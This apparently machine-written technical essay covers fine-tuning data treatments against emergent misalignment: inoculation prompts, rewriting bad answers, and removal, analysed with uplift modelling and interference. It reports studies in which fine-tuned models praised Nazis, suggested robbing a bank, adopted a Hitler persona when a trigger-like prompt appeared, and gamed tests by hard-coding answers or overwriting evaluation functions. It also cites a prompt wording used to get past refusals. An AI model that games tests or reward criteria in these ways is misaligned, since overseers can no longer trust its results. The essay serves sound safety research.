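# Targeting safety interventions at individual training examples

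## Background: training data changes as treatments

Developers adapt a general-purpose language model to a job by training it further on worked examples. The model learns the job, but it often also learns other things in the examples, such as careless advice or flattery. A developer who notices the problem before training can add a prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour, rewrite the answer, or remove the example. Each of these changes is a *treatment*, as in medicine and causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions. Developers usually apply one treatment to a whole dataset, although its effect differs from example to example. Marketing analysts faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they had to decide which customers should get an offer. The methods they developed, called uplift modelling, partly carry over to training data.

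### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, they then train it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want.

A training example has two parts, a *prompt* and a *target*. The prompt is everything the model receives, which includes the user's question and often a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) before it. The target is the answer the model should learn to produce. At each training step, the model assigns a probability to every token of the target, given the prompt and the earlier target tokens. The loss is the sum of −log P(token | prompt, earlier target tokens), so it is large when the model gives the target a low probability. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights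 to reduce the loss.

The loss is usually summed over the target alone. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, masks the loss on the user's prompts. The model does not learn to write the prompt, but it learns to produce the target in response to it, so changing only the prompt can alter what the model learns from an unchanged target.

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained on 13,698 examples in batches of 16, which makes 857 updates in a single pass through the data, with each example used in one update. A *run* is one complete training of this kind, on one version of the dataset and with one random seed. The seed fixes the starting values of the newly added weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed give slightly different models.

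### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it *emergent misalignment*. Their dataset held 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data.

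According to a Japanese-language press release from Nature Asia on the version of the work that *Nature* published in January 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

Two comparison datasets narrow down the cause. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second comparison is more informative because the answers were still insecure and only the stated reason for them differed. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples does behave badly when a test question contains cues from the training prompts.

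Training data other than code can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Only the models trained on wrong answers became misaligned. When a user asked for ways to make money fast, a model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some emergent misalignment by training on harmless-looking answers that expressed odd tastes in art and music.

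Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to personas that a model learns in pretraining, some of which give bad advice. When the model is then trained on bad advice, strengthening one of these personas is an easy way to lower the loss, but it also brings out that persona's other behavior. As evidence, they found internal features of GPT-4o that correspond to such personas, and could raise or lower misalignment by amplifying or suppressing them.

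Most of these experiments report a *misalignment rate*, the share of a model's answers to a fixed set of questions that a second model, the judge, rates as misaligned. Epifano used 56 questions with 20 answers to each, and counted an answer as misaligned if the judge scored it above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment, both out of 100. Paulo and colleagues used 44 questions and a ten-point scale. Because the questions and scoring differ between studies, misalignment rates are safe to compare only within a study.

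### Three treatments for one bad answer

In one of the health questions that Wang and colleagues generated, a user gets frequent nosebleeds after sitting in a sauna. The subtly wrong answer recommends a daily low-dose aspirin before the sauna to thin the blood. It also recommends tilting the head back during a bleed and seeing a doctor only if the bleeding lasts more than twenty minutes. Aspirin makes bleeding worse, so a developer would not want a model to learn from this answer as it stands.

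The developer could add an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that asks for the undesired behaviour during training and is left out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues used the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The developer would put that sentence before the nosebleed question and leave the question and the aspirin answer unchanged. Because the instruction now accounts for the bad advice, there is less pressure during training to change how the model behaves without it.

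Rewriting keeps an example's question and replaces its answer. Wang and colleagues give a correct answer that could replace the original. It advises drinking enough, keeping the nose moist with a saline spray, cutting down on the heat, and consulting a professional, because repeated nosebleeds can have other causes. For his own experiments, Epifano had a language model write the corrections. He instructed it to answer the same question accurately and safely, keep the format and tone, and stay within 25% of the original length, so that little apart from the content would change.

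Removing an example deletes the question along with the answer, so the model never sees the aspirin advice but also gets no practice answering questions about nosebleeds. The loss is greater when the example also shows a desired trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a code sample that is well documented but has a security hole. The paper calls an example *mixed* if it shows both the desired and the undesired trait, and *clean* if it shows only the desired one. When most of a dataset is mixed, removing every example with the undesired trait leaves little to train on.

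These treatments can have different effects. Epifano took 1,712 bad medical answers, a random quarter of those in his dataset, and deleted them in one version of the data and rewrote them in another. The misalignment rate was 28.5% with the original data, 26.8% after deletion and 19.5% after rewriting. With three runs per version, he could not distinguish the drop after deletion from no change, but the drop after rewriting was clear.

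### Average effects and individual effects

The terms for such comparisons are easier to learn from an example that doesn't involve a model. Suppose an insurance company wants fewer customers to leave, and considers phoning them before their policies run out. Each customer has two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is whether the customer renews if the company calls, and Y(0) is whether the customer renews if it doesn't. The effect of the call on that customer is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because the company either calls the customer or doesn't, and the other outcome remains hypothetical (Zhang, Li and Liu, 2021, *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling*). But the company can estimate the *average effect* with an experiment, by choosing at random which customers to call and comparing the renewal rates of the two groups.

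Belbahri, Murua and colleagues (2019), in *Qini-based Uplift Regression*, analysed an experiment of this kind at a large North American insurer. Over three months, advisors made courtesy calls about 18,672 home insurance policies that were coming up for renewal, and made no calls about another 2,325. The renewal rate was 96.90% without a call and 96.50% with one. The researchers see some evidence that calling slightly reduced renewals. But the gap of 0.4 percentage points is only about as large as its standard error, so the counts are also quite compatible with an average effect of zero.

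The calls may have affected some customers even if the average effect is near zero. Each customer has two potential outcomes, each yes or no, so there are four kinds of customer. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) uses the names below; other authors call the last group "sleeping dogs".

| Group | Renews without a call | Renews with a call | Effect of the call |
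|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadables | No | Yes | +1 |
| Sure things | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Lost causes | No | No | 0 |
| Do-not-disturbs | Yes | No | −1 |

The average effect is the share of persuadables minus the share of do-not-disturbs. If we take the insurer's two rates at face value, that difference is −0.4 percentage points, but the share of persuadables could be anything from zero to 3.1%. The renewal rates would be the same at either extreme. If there are no persuadables and 0.4% of customers are do-not-disturbs, the company should stop calling. But if 3.1% are persuadables and 3.5% are do-not-disturbs, it could keep every customer by calling exactly the right people.

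Analysts can't see which group a customer belongs to, so they look for observable features that are associated with a larger or smaller effect. They estimate the average effect among customers who share the features x, written E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]. If this average changes with x, the effect is *heterogeneous*. In a medical example from Zhang and colleagues, radiotherapy for breast cancer lengthened survival in two groups of patients with particular patterns of gene activity, shortened it in a third and made little difference in a fourth.

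In marketing, *uplift* is the change in an outcome that a treatment causes, as opposed to the level of the outcome. Analysts estimate it by comparing treated and untreated customers with the same features. The comparison is fair if treatment is assigned at random and treating one customer does not affect another.

Whom to target depends on whether we rank people by the level of an outcome or by how much an intervention would change it. A company that wants to keep customers might call those most likely to leave, which is ranking by level. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) criticizes this approach because some of those customers will leave whatever the company does, and others had been vaguely thinking of cancelling and do so because the call reminds them.

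In *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, Radcliffe and Surry describe a mobile phone operator whose retention campaign raised the share of customers leaving from 9% to 10%. When the operator aimed the campaign only at the 30% of customers picked by an uplift model, the share leaving fell below 8%. They also describe a mailing by US Bank. Mailing the 30% of customers whom a conventional model rated most likely to buy produced almost no additional sales, because they would have bought anyway. A different 30%, chosen by expected uplift, produced 90% of the additional sales that came from mailing everyone. Radcliffe and Surry worked for firms with a commercial interest in uplift modelling, and these are presumably among their better cases. They concede that the method does not always beat simpler ones and needs far more data.

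### From customers to training examples

In fine-tuning, the units are training examples and the treatment is a prompt, a rewrite or a removal. The outcome is a measure of the finished model, such as its misalignment rate or how well it has kept the desired trait. One serious difference from the customer case is that all the examples in a run train a single model, whereas each customer renews separately. An example therefore has no outcome of its own, so the effect of treating it needs a more careful definition.

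Even so, there is good evidence that the effects are heterogeneous. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on thousands of pieces of bad career advice, and it became misaligned at a rate of about 45%. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed that rate. Although all of the examples were bad advice, removing the fifth estimated to have the most influence on misalignment lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. The average effect was roughly zero here even though there were effects in both directions, whereas the insurer's figures show only that this is possible.

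The four groups also apply loosely to training examples. A bad answer is like a persuadable if treating it makes the finished model better behaved. A clean example that does no harm with or without the treatment is like a sure thing. A bad answer is like a lost cause if removing it achieves nothing because thousands of similar answers remain, and Epifano's deletions look much like this. But rewriting the same answers did have an effect, so an example's group depends on the treatment.

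The most likely do-not-disturbs are clean examples under an inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used datasets in which 5% of the examples were clean, and compared putting the inoculation prompt on every example with giving the clean ones an ordinary assistant prompt instead. On average over six pairs of traits, using the ordinary prompt on clean examples preserved more of the desired trait and reduced *leakage*, the appearance of the undesired trait under prompts that do not ask for it. However, leakage increased when the undesired trait was a poetic style.

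Developers still usually treat every example, because adding the same instruction to all of them avoids having to find out which ones are bad. This can weaken the desired trait, since the model never sees good behaviour without the instruction, and can let bad behaviour leak through once the instruction is removed.

To treat only some examples, a developer needs an *assignment*, the full list of which examples receive which treatment in a training run. The budget may be the number of answers that experts have time to correct, or the share of the data that the developer can do without. Within that budget, the developer has to decide which examples to change and how, and find out how much the changes worsen the model's behaviour on everything else.

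## Defining the effect when all examples train one model

Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has n examples. An assignment is a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the treatment that example i receives, or 0 if it receives none. If there is only one possible treatment, aᵢ is either 1 or 0. Y(a) is the outcome of training under assignment a, averaged over runs with different seeds. The outcome could be the finished model's misalignment rate, for instance.

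Y(a) also depends on the base model, the learning rate and every other training choice. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls these choices together a training recipe, and defines the effect of a treatment as a difference in expected outcomes under a given recipe. So an effect measured on a small model may not hold for a large one.

The effect of treating example i is the change in the outcome when aᵢ goes from 0 to 1 and the rest of the assignment, written a₋ᵢ, stays as it is:

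Y(aᵢ = 1, a₋ᵢ) − Y(aᵢ = 0, a₋ᵢ)

If the outcome is the misalignment rate, a negative effect is an improvement. To calculate the effect, we must specify a₋ᵢ, the interventions applied to all the other examples. For instance, rewriting one piece of bad medical advice may have no effect if the rest of the dataset is unchanged, but may have one if the developer has already rewritten all the similar advice.

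The effect of treating a group S is defined in the same way, except that all the members of S change together:

Y(S treated, the rest fixed) − Y(S untreated, the rest fixed)

A treatment rule r assigns each example a treatment aᵢ = r(xᵢ) based on its features xᵢ, which produces a full assignment. The total effect of the rule is the outcome under that assignment minus the outcome with no treatment at all. Its average effect per example is the mean, over all n examples, of the single-example effect when the rule has assigned the treatments of all the other examples. If the rule involves chance, we also average over the assignments it might produce. The total effect need not equal n times the average effect, for reasons we explain in the next few pages.

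### Why every example interferes with every other

Uplift estimates assume that treating one customer does not affect another. Statisticians call this assumption *no interference*, and most methods for estimating effects rely on it. It fails in vaccine trials, because vaccinating some people also protects their neighbours.

The no-interference assumption always fails in fine-tuning, because each example changes the weights and the model uses the same weights to answer every question. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a complete interference graph, in which every example is linked to every other. The links exist even within a single update. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) divides the progress made in one update among the examples in the batch, and each example's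 share includes a term for its overlap with each of the others. An example gets less credit if the rest of the batch pushes the weights the same way.

A customer has two potential outcomes, but a dataset of n examples with one possible treatment has 2ⁿ, one for each assignment, and nobody can explore more than a tiny fraction of them. Unlike the insurer, a developer can go back to the same base model and train it again on a different assignment, so the effect of treating a single example is measurable in principle. But that effect is usually far too small to see against the variation between seeds, and each attempt requires a training run.

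### Local and global outcomes

A *global* outcome, such as the misalignment rate, has one value for the whole model. A *local* outcome, written Yᵢ(a), is the model's behaviour or loss on prompts like example i. For the nosebleed question in the previous section, it could be the loss on the aspirin answer, or how often the model recommends aspirin when asked about nosebleeds.

A single run yields n local outcomes but only one value of a global outcome, with nothing to compare it with. If the developer assigned the treatment by coin flip, the difference between the average local outcomes of treated and untreated examples estimates the average local effect. König and colleagues note that such single-run designs estimate only average effects, not the effect for a particular unit, and that they require an assumption of no interference, which is hard to defend when all units share the same parameters.

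Even and colleagues worked out when this kind of estimate is still sound. They studied membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The treatment is the inclusion of a record, and the local outcome is a score such as the negative of the model's loss on that record. The rigorous way to measure the effect is to train a separate model for each record and flip a coin to decide whether to include it, which is equivalent to a randomised trial. A method that needs less compute is to flip a coin for each of n records and train one model on all the selected records, which is a randomised trial with interference.

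In place of no interference, they assume that training is stable in two respects:

- *Error stability*: replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on a new example by at most α.
- *Uniform training stability*: replacing any one training example changes the loss on each of the other training examples by at most β.

They then prove that, with high probability and for outcomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error of the one-run estimate is at most of the order of

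1/√n + α√n + β√n

The term 1/√n is the sampling error of any trial with n units. The other two terms come from interference, and they vanish if α and β shrink faster than 1/√n as the data grows. For regularised convex problems, α is about 1/N, where N is the size of the whole training set, which is fast enough. Stochastic gradient descent (the standard way of training neural networks) can do nearly as well if the loss is smooth and training stops early. β is small for models that fit their training data almost perfectly.

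It is less clear whether fine-tuned language models meet these conditions. Their training is not convex, and a model that sees each example only once, as Epifano's did, may not fit its data closely. Even and colleagues found that one-run and many-run results nearly matched in experiments with linear regression on synthetic data. Their main experiments with language models instead addressed differences between the records inside and outside the training set. The theorem also covers only scores based on the loss, so a developer who has a judge model rate the answers would have to assume that the ratings are stable too.

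Even when the conditions hold, the examples can have a large effect together. If each of 6,000 examples can shift the expected loss by 1/6,000, together they could shift it by 1, its full range. Emergent misalignment is a joint effect of this kind.

| Outcome | What one run can identify | What many runs can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The average effect of a randomly assigned treatment, if training is stable | Also the effect for a given example or cluster, and how it depends on the treatment of the rest |
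| Global | Only the level of the outcome under one assignment | The effect of treating a group or of following a rule; single-example effects in principle |

Local outcomes are easy to measure, but the main safety question is usually about a global one. The model that suggested robbing a bank had trained on bad advice about cars, and no test of its answers about cars would have revealed the problem. The two kinds of outcome can also behave differently. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured how removing a group of training points changes a model's loss. The loss on the removed points never falls, but the loss on separate test data can rise or fall. Local outcomes are better suited to checking that a treatment changed what the model learned from the treated examples.

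One partial solution is to run several experiments in one training run and measure a separate outcome for each. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, did this with ten experiments on subjects such as memorisation, poisoning and mathematical reasoning, which together altered 1.8% of the training data. They call the experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution regardless of which others are present. To test this, they took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data of one experiment at a time, and measured all the outcomes each time. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another's outcome. They did find clear effects when they applied the same test to standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points.

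The paper advises care when two experiments target similar behaviour or change a large part of the data. Safety treatments in fine-tuning often do both, since a developer may treat half the dataset to change a single trait.

### Redundant examples

Interference is most misleading when two examples, or two clusters of examples, teach the same thing. Suppose clusters A and B both contain bad medical advice, and either one is enough to teach the model to be careless. The table gives invented misalignment rates for this case and for one in which the clusters contribute separately.

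| Treated | Redundant clusters | Additive clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 30% |
| A alone | 30% | 20% |
| B alone | 30% | 20% |
| Both | 10% | 10% |

If the clusters are redundant, treating either A or B alone does not change the rate, but treating both lowers it by 20 points. A developer who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that both are harmless. If the clusters are additive, treating each one lowers the rate by 10 points whether or not the other is treated, so treating both lowers it by 20 points.

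The *interaction* measures how far a case is from additive:

Y(both) − Y(A alone) − Y(B alone) + Y(neither)

It is 10 − 30 − 30 + 30 = −20 points for the redundant clusters and 10 − 20 − 20 + 30 = 0 for the additive ones.

The starting point also matters. If the developer has already treated B, treating A lowers the rate by 20 points, and the same is true of treating B after A. The two single effects add up to zero when measured from an untreated dataset, but to 40 points, twice the real joint effect, when measured from a fully treated one. If a coin flip decides whether to treat B, treating A lowers the rate by 10 points on average. Each figure is correct but measures a different effect, so a report of a single-example effect should state how the other examples were treated.

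### Can single-example estimates be added up?

Retraining a model without each example in turn is too expensive, so researchers often estimate the effects with *influence functions*. The method calculates how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly less, then extrapolates in a straight line to removing it altogether. For a group S, the estimated effect of removal on an outcome f is

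(1/n) · Σ ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the examples i in S

Here θ is the trained weights, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, ∇f is the gradient of the outcome, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Each example contributes one term, so the estimate for a group is always the sum of the estimates for its members. This additivity comes from the linear approximation, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out, and the effect of actually retraining may not be additive.

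The sums can still be useful. In each of five datasets, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups of training points, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They deliberately made many of the groups coherent so that the approximation would do badly, then retrained a logistic regression model without each group in turn. The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small, sometimes by a wide margin. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) offers some theoretical support by showing that the effect of deleting a group, averaged over random training subsets, equals the sum of the individual influences plus a residual term.

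But nothing guarantees a small residual. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial cases in which the sum and a more accurate approximation have opposite signs. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, showed that adding up can fail in linear regression even when the single effects are exactly right. If a dataset has c identical copies of a point, the effect of removing all of them, divided by the effect of removing one, is

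c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

where h is the point's leverage, a measure of how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself. With two copies and h = 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one. As h approaches 1/c, the ratio grows without limit. They call this amplification, and it resembles the redundant clusters above: while one copy remains, it does most of the work of both. They also describe cancellation, in which removing two points has less effect than removing just one of them. Recalculating the scores after each removal captures some of these interactions, at a higher cost.

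Heo and colleagues add a correction to the sum of individual influences for each pair of examples. The correction is large when both examples change the outcome in the same way. They tested it on groups of similar examples in small models, including neural networks. The plain sum ranked the groups well in some settings and hardly better than chance in others, and the correction raised its rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67. They also used both methods to choose 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over seven tasks, the model scored 57.3 with the examples that had the highest individual influence, 63.0 with random examples and 66.9 with examples chosen using the correction. Examples with the highest individual influence tend to resemble one another, so choosing only those covers too narrow a range.

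These were choices about which useful examples to add. When harmful examples are removed, the sum of their single-example scores may be either too large or too small. The correction by Heo and colleagues implies diminishing returns when each removal lowers the loss, whereas the redundant clusters have increasing returns. In the experiments of Koh and colleagues, sums tended to be too small, but not for groups whose removal improved the test loss, which is the case most like a safety treatment. A sum is therefore a reasonable way to propose a group, but the developer still has to train without the group to learn its effect.

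### Choosing the unit

So far the unit of treatment has been a training example or a cluster of them, but it could also be a single token or everything from one data source. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating effects for the same unit that the developer will change. It adds that removing data, changing its weight and replacing it are separate interventions, so an estimate for one does not apply to another.

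Tokens make sense as units when only part of a text is harmful. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving related subjects such as biology. They compared dropping whole documents with filtering only the medical tokens, which kept the rest of each document in place. To filter a token, they ignored the loss on it, and in one variant they also replaced it with a placeholder. For the same drop in medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, models trained using token filtering with the placeholder performed only as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

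Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with toxic language in *IF-GUIDE*. Removing up to 10% of documents, chosen by influence, reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model markedly less fluent. They reduced toxicity much more, by up to a factor of ten, when they scored individual tokens and penalised the model for predicting about 2% of them. This is weaker evidence for small units than the medical experiment, because they changed the scoring method and the treatment at the same time.

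Both studies trained models from scratch on long documents. Fine-tuning answers are much shorter, and a prompt can only apply to a whole example. A rewrite also normally covers the whole answer, even if only the sentence about aspirin is dangerous. The example is therefore the natural unit for prompts and rewrites, while removal could in principle be applied to individual tokens.

Clusters by topic work well when examples are redundant. If near-duplicates are in the same cluster, the developer treats them together and can detect their effect. Larger units also have larger effects, which are easier to detect. But opposite effects within a cluster can cancel out, as Matlin and colleagues warn about broad categories in general. The bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues used would look like a single topic, yet removing different fifths of it moved misalignment in opposite directions.

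A data source is the right unit when the decision is about the source, such as whether to keep buying answers from a contractor. *TiKMiX* (2025) estimates influence for whole domains of pretraining data, partly because estimating it for each sample would take too much computation. Koh and colleagues estimated the influence of individual crowdworkers who wrote sentences for a language-understanding dataset. The number of examples a worker contributed did not predict that worker's influence on test performance, and workers who improved performance on some genres of text worsened it on others. A source's effect may therefore depend on which outcome is measured.

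### Keeping the amount of training fixed

Removing examples also shortens training, unless the developer compensates. Deleting as many examples as Epifano did would shorten a single pass through his data by about an eighth. A model trained less may be less misaligned only because it has moved less far from the base model, and it may also have learned less of the task. Prompts and rewrites leave the number of examples unchanged, so comparing them with plain removal mixes the effect of content with the effect of training length.

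One remedy is to fill the gap with other data. Bordt and Pawelczyk kept the total constant by replacing ordinary texts with their experimental ones. In fine-tuning, the filler could be harmless examples from the same field, though the treatment is then a replacement, and good filler may have an effect of its own. The developer could instead repeat some of the remaining examples until the number of updates matches, which gives those examples more weight. The developer could also leave the gap and compare with a run that lost the same number of randomly chosen examples. This isolates the effect of which examples were removed, but it no longer shows how removal compares with leaving the data alone. Since each option defines a different effect, the developer should choose one before the first run and use it throughout.

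## Choosing between a prompt, a rewrite and removal

An example with prompt x and target y adds −log P(y | x) to the training loss. An inoculation prompt p changes the context, so the term becomes −log P(y | p, x). A rewrite replaces y with a new target y′, which gives −log P(y′ | x), and removal deletes the term. Only the inoculation prompt still trains the model to produce the bad answer y, though in an unusual context.

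### How an inoculation prompt works

A model computes a score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target token's score is P − 1, where P is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the model gives "aspirin" a probability of 0.1 in the nosebleed answer. Training then pushes the score up with a strength of 0.9. If an instruction to give bad advice has raised the probability to 0.9, the strength is only 0.1. The weights change less, so less of the bad advice carries over to prompts without the instruction.

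Tan and colleagues tested this account on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from the data. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered ordinary questions in English, still often in capitals. When they used a prompt about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. The Spanish prompt also weakened the capitals habit in GPT-4.1, though not in a smaller Qwen model. Removal was not an option because every example contained both habits.

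During the Qwen model's training with the Spanish prompt in the data, capitalised English answers to a neutral prompt soon became almost certain, while the probability of lower-case Spanish answers levelled off early. In another experiment, the model first learned that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. The prompt seems to work through what the model already associates with it.

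The one-line prompt about a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, odd aesthetic tastes, and *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a test without doing the task as intended. A placebo prompt, worded much like an effective one but with no mention of faulty code, did not help, so a difference between the training prompt and the later prompt is not enough. The inoculated models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, without the prompt. An instruction about general malice reduces the spread to other subjects, but a developer who also wants secure code needs a different prompt or a different treatment.

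In a separate paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model still learns the useful part of the data. They ran four experiments, mostly on small open models.

| Training data | Desired trait | Undesired trait | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that hard-codes the answer to the one visible test | Solving the problem | Passing only that test | More correct solutions, less cheating |
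| Restaurant reviews where a mention of ambiance always goes with a high rating | Rating the review | Relying on the mention of ambiance | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Maths questions where the user's proposed answer is always right | Solving the problem | Agreeing with wrong answers | Less agreement with most prompts that call the user correct, often at a small cost in accuracy |
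| Reddit replies that are both persuasive and abusive | Persuasion | Abuse | Less abuse with four of five prompts |

In the coding experiment, the model trained only on cheating answers, yet with two of the four prompts it solved more problems after training than before. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions from those answers, which it could not have done if they had been removed.

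The mechanism is still disputed. In an online discussion of the two papers, a member of the second team said the original idea was to make the instructions agree with the behaviour, so that the model would not learn to disobey. That researcher now thinks the prompt instead makes the model behave worse than the examples in the training data, so training does not strengthen a cheating persona. Another commenter thinks the prompt ties the behaviour to a context. These explanations imply different behaviour when a similar context appears later.

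### Choosing the wording

If inoculation works by making the bad answer unsurprising, the prompt that best elicits the trait before training should also inoculate best. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt elicited the trait from the original model, and correlated this with how well the prompt inoculated. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 both for the maths questions and for coding with the Mixtral model. The measurement requires no fine-tuning, so a developer can screen dozens of prompts for little money.

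The rule has several exceptions:

- No prompt elicited any cheating from the Qwen 2 base model, but some inoculated it well. Nobody had trained this model to follow instructions, so its response to an instruction says little.
- Three prompts in the maths experiment elicited a lot of agreement but inoculated poorly. Still, every prompt that elicited no extra agreement also failed to inoculate, so the test is good at ruling prompts out.
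- For Mixtral, a worked example of cheating elicited none but was an effective inoculation.
- "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

Prompts may also fail because of refusals. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts meant to elicit bad medical advice and other misaligned answers often didn't work, perhaps because the original model rejects harmful requests. The best of ten rephrasings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor", which got around the refusals more often. A sensible procedure is to test how well many wordings elicit the behavior, then do short training runs with the best few.

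### What an inoculation prompt leaves behind

An inoculation prompt is the treatment that takes the least work, because it is one sentence long and nobody has to write correct answers. But the developer has to know the undesired trait in advance, and the model still learns it in some form. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out emergent misalignment in a model they had inoculated against it.

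Dubiński and colleagues examined this on a dataset with 90 answers that match Hitler's biography and 3,000 ordinary ones. The 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction. Given that instruction, GPT-4.1 models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers. Training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed this in nine of ten runs. But with the same system prompt at test time, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in some runs. A differently worded inoculation prompt made the persona much less likely to return, and only system prompts very close to that wording brought it back.

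Training on answers the model itself wrote under the inoculation prompt can reduce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues did this with deliberately wrong trivia answers. When they tested GPT-4.1 with the exact inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. With similar or opposite prompts, they saw no misalignment. The method also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

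Replacing ordinary words with an invented token does not solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used such a token in its training prompts, and mentioning the token at test time raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like the training data and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others. Negating the prompt often still brought out the behaviour. These results fit the view that the prompt partly ties the trait to a context, which the model detects by surface features as much as by meaning. Dymkiewicz and colleagues try to narrow that context by making the trait depend on a password as well as the prompt.

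Inoculation prompts have smaller drawbacks too. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six inoculated models became more likely to obey requests for the undesired behaviour, and preliminary experiments suggest that longer training weakens the protection. The evidence on clean examples is mixed. Adding the prompt to clean data did not significantly reduce task performance in any of their experiments, but it made one model worse at following instructions in general. They also got good results when half of the coding answers were correct. But when only half of the code in Tan and colleagues' dataset was insecure, a general prompt about malice had little effect, and they needed one that described when the bad behaviour occurs. These conflicting results are one reason to consider inoculating only the mixed examples.

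### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning the answers are fixed, so an instruction to misbehave cannot make them worse. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens those that score well. An instruction to cheat would make the model cheat more often, and training would reinforce the cheating that scored well.

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues avoid this in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* by using two prompts. The model first writes its answers under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour. The developer then swaps in a more permissive prompt and updates the model as if it had answered that one. Any cheating is then trained as a response to a prompt that allowed it, while honest answers teach the model to be honest even when it has permission to cheat. Without any change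 to the scoring, the method reduced flattery, gaming the criteria for a chat answer, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, and overwriting the evaluation function. One drawback is that the model trains on a different prompt from the one it answered, while many reinforcement learning algorithms assume the two are the same.

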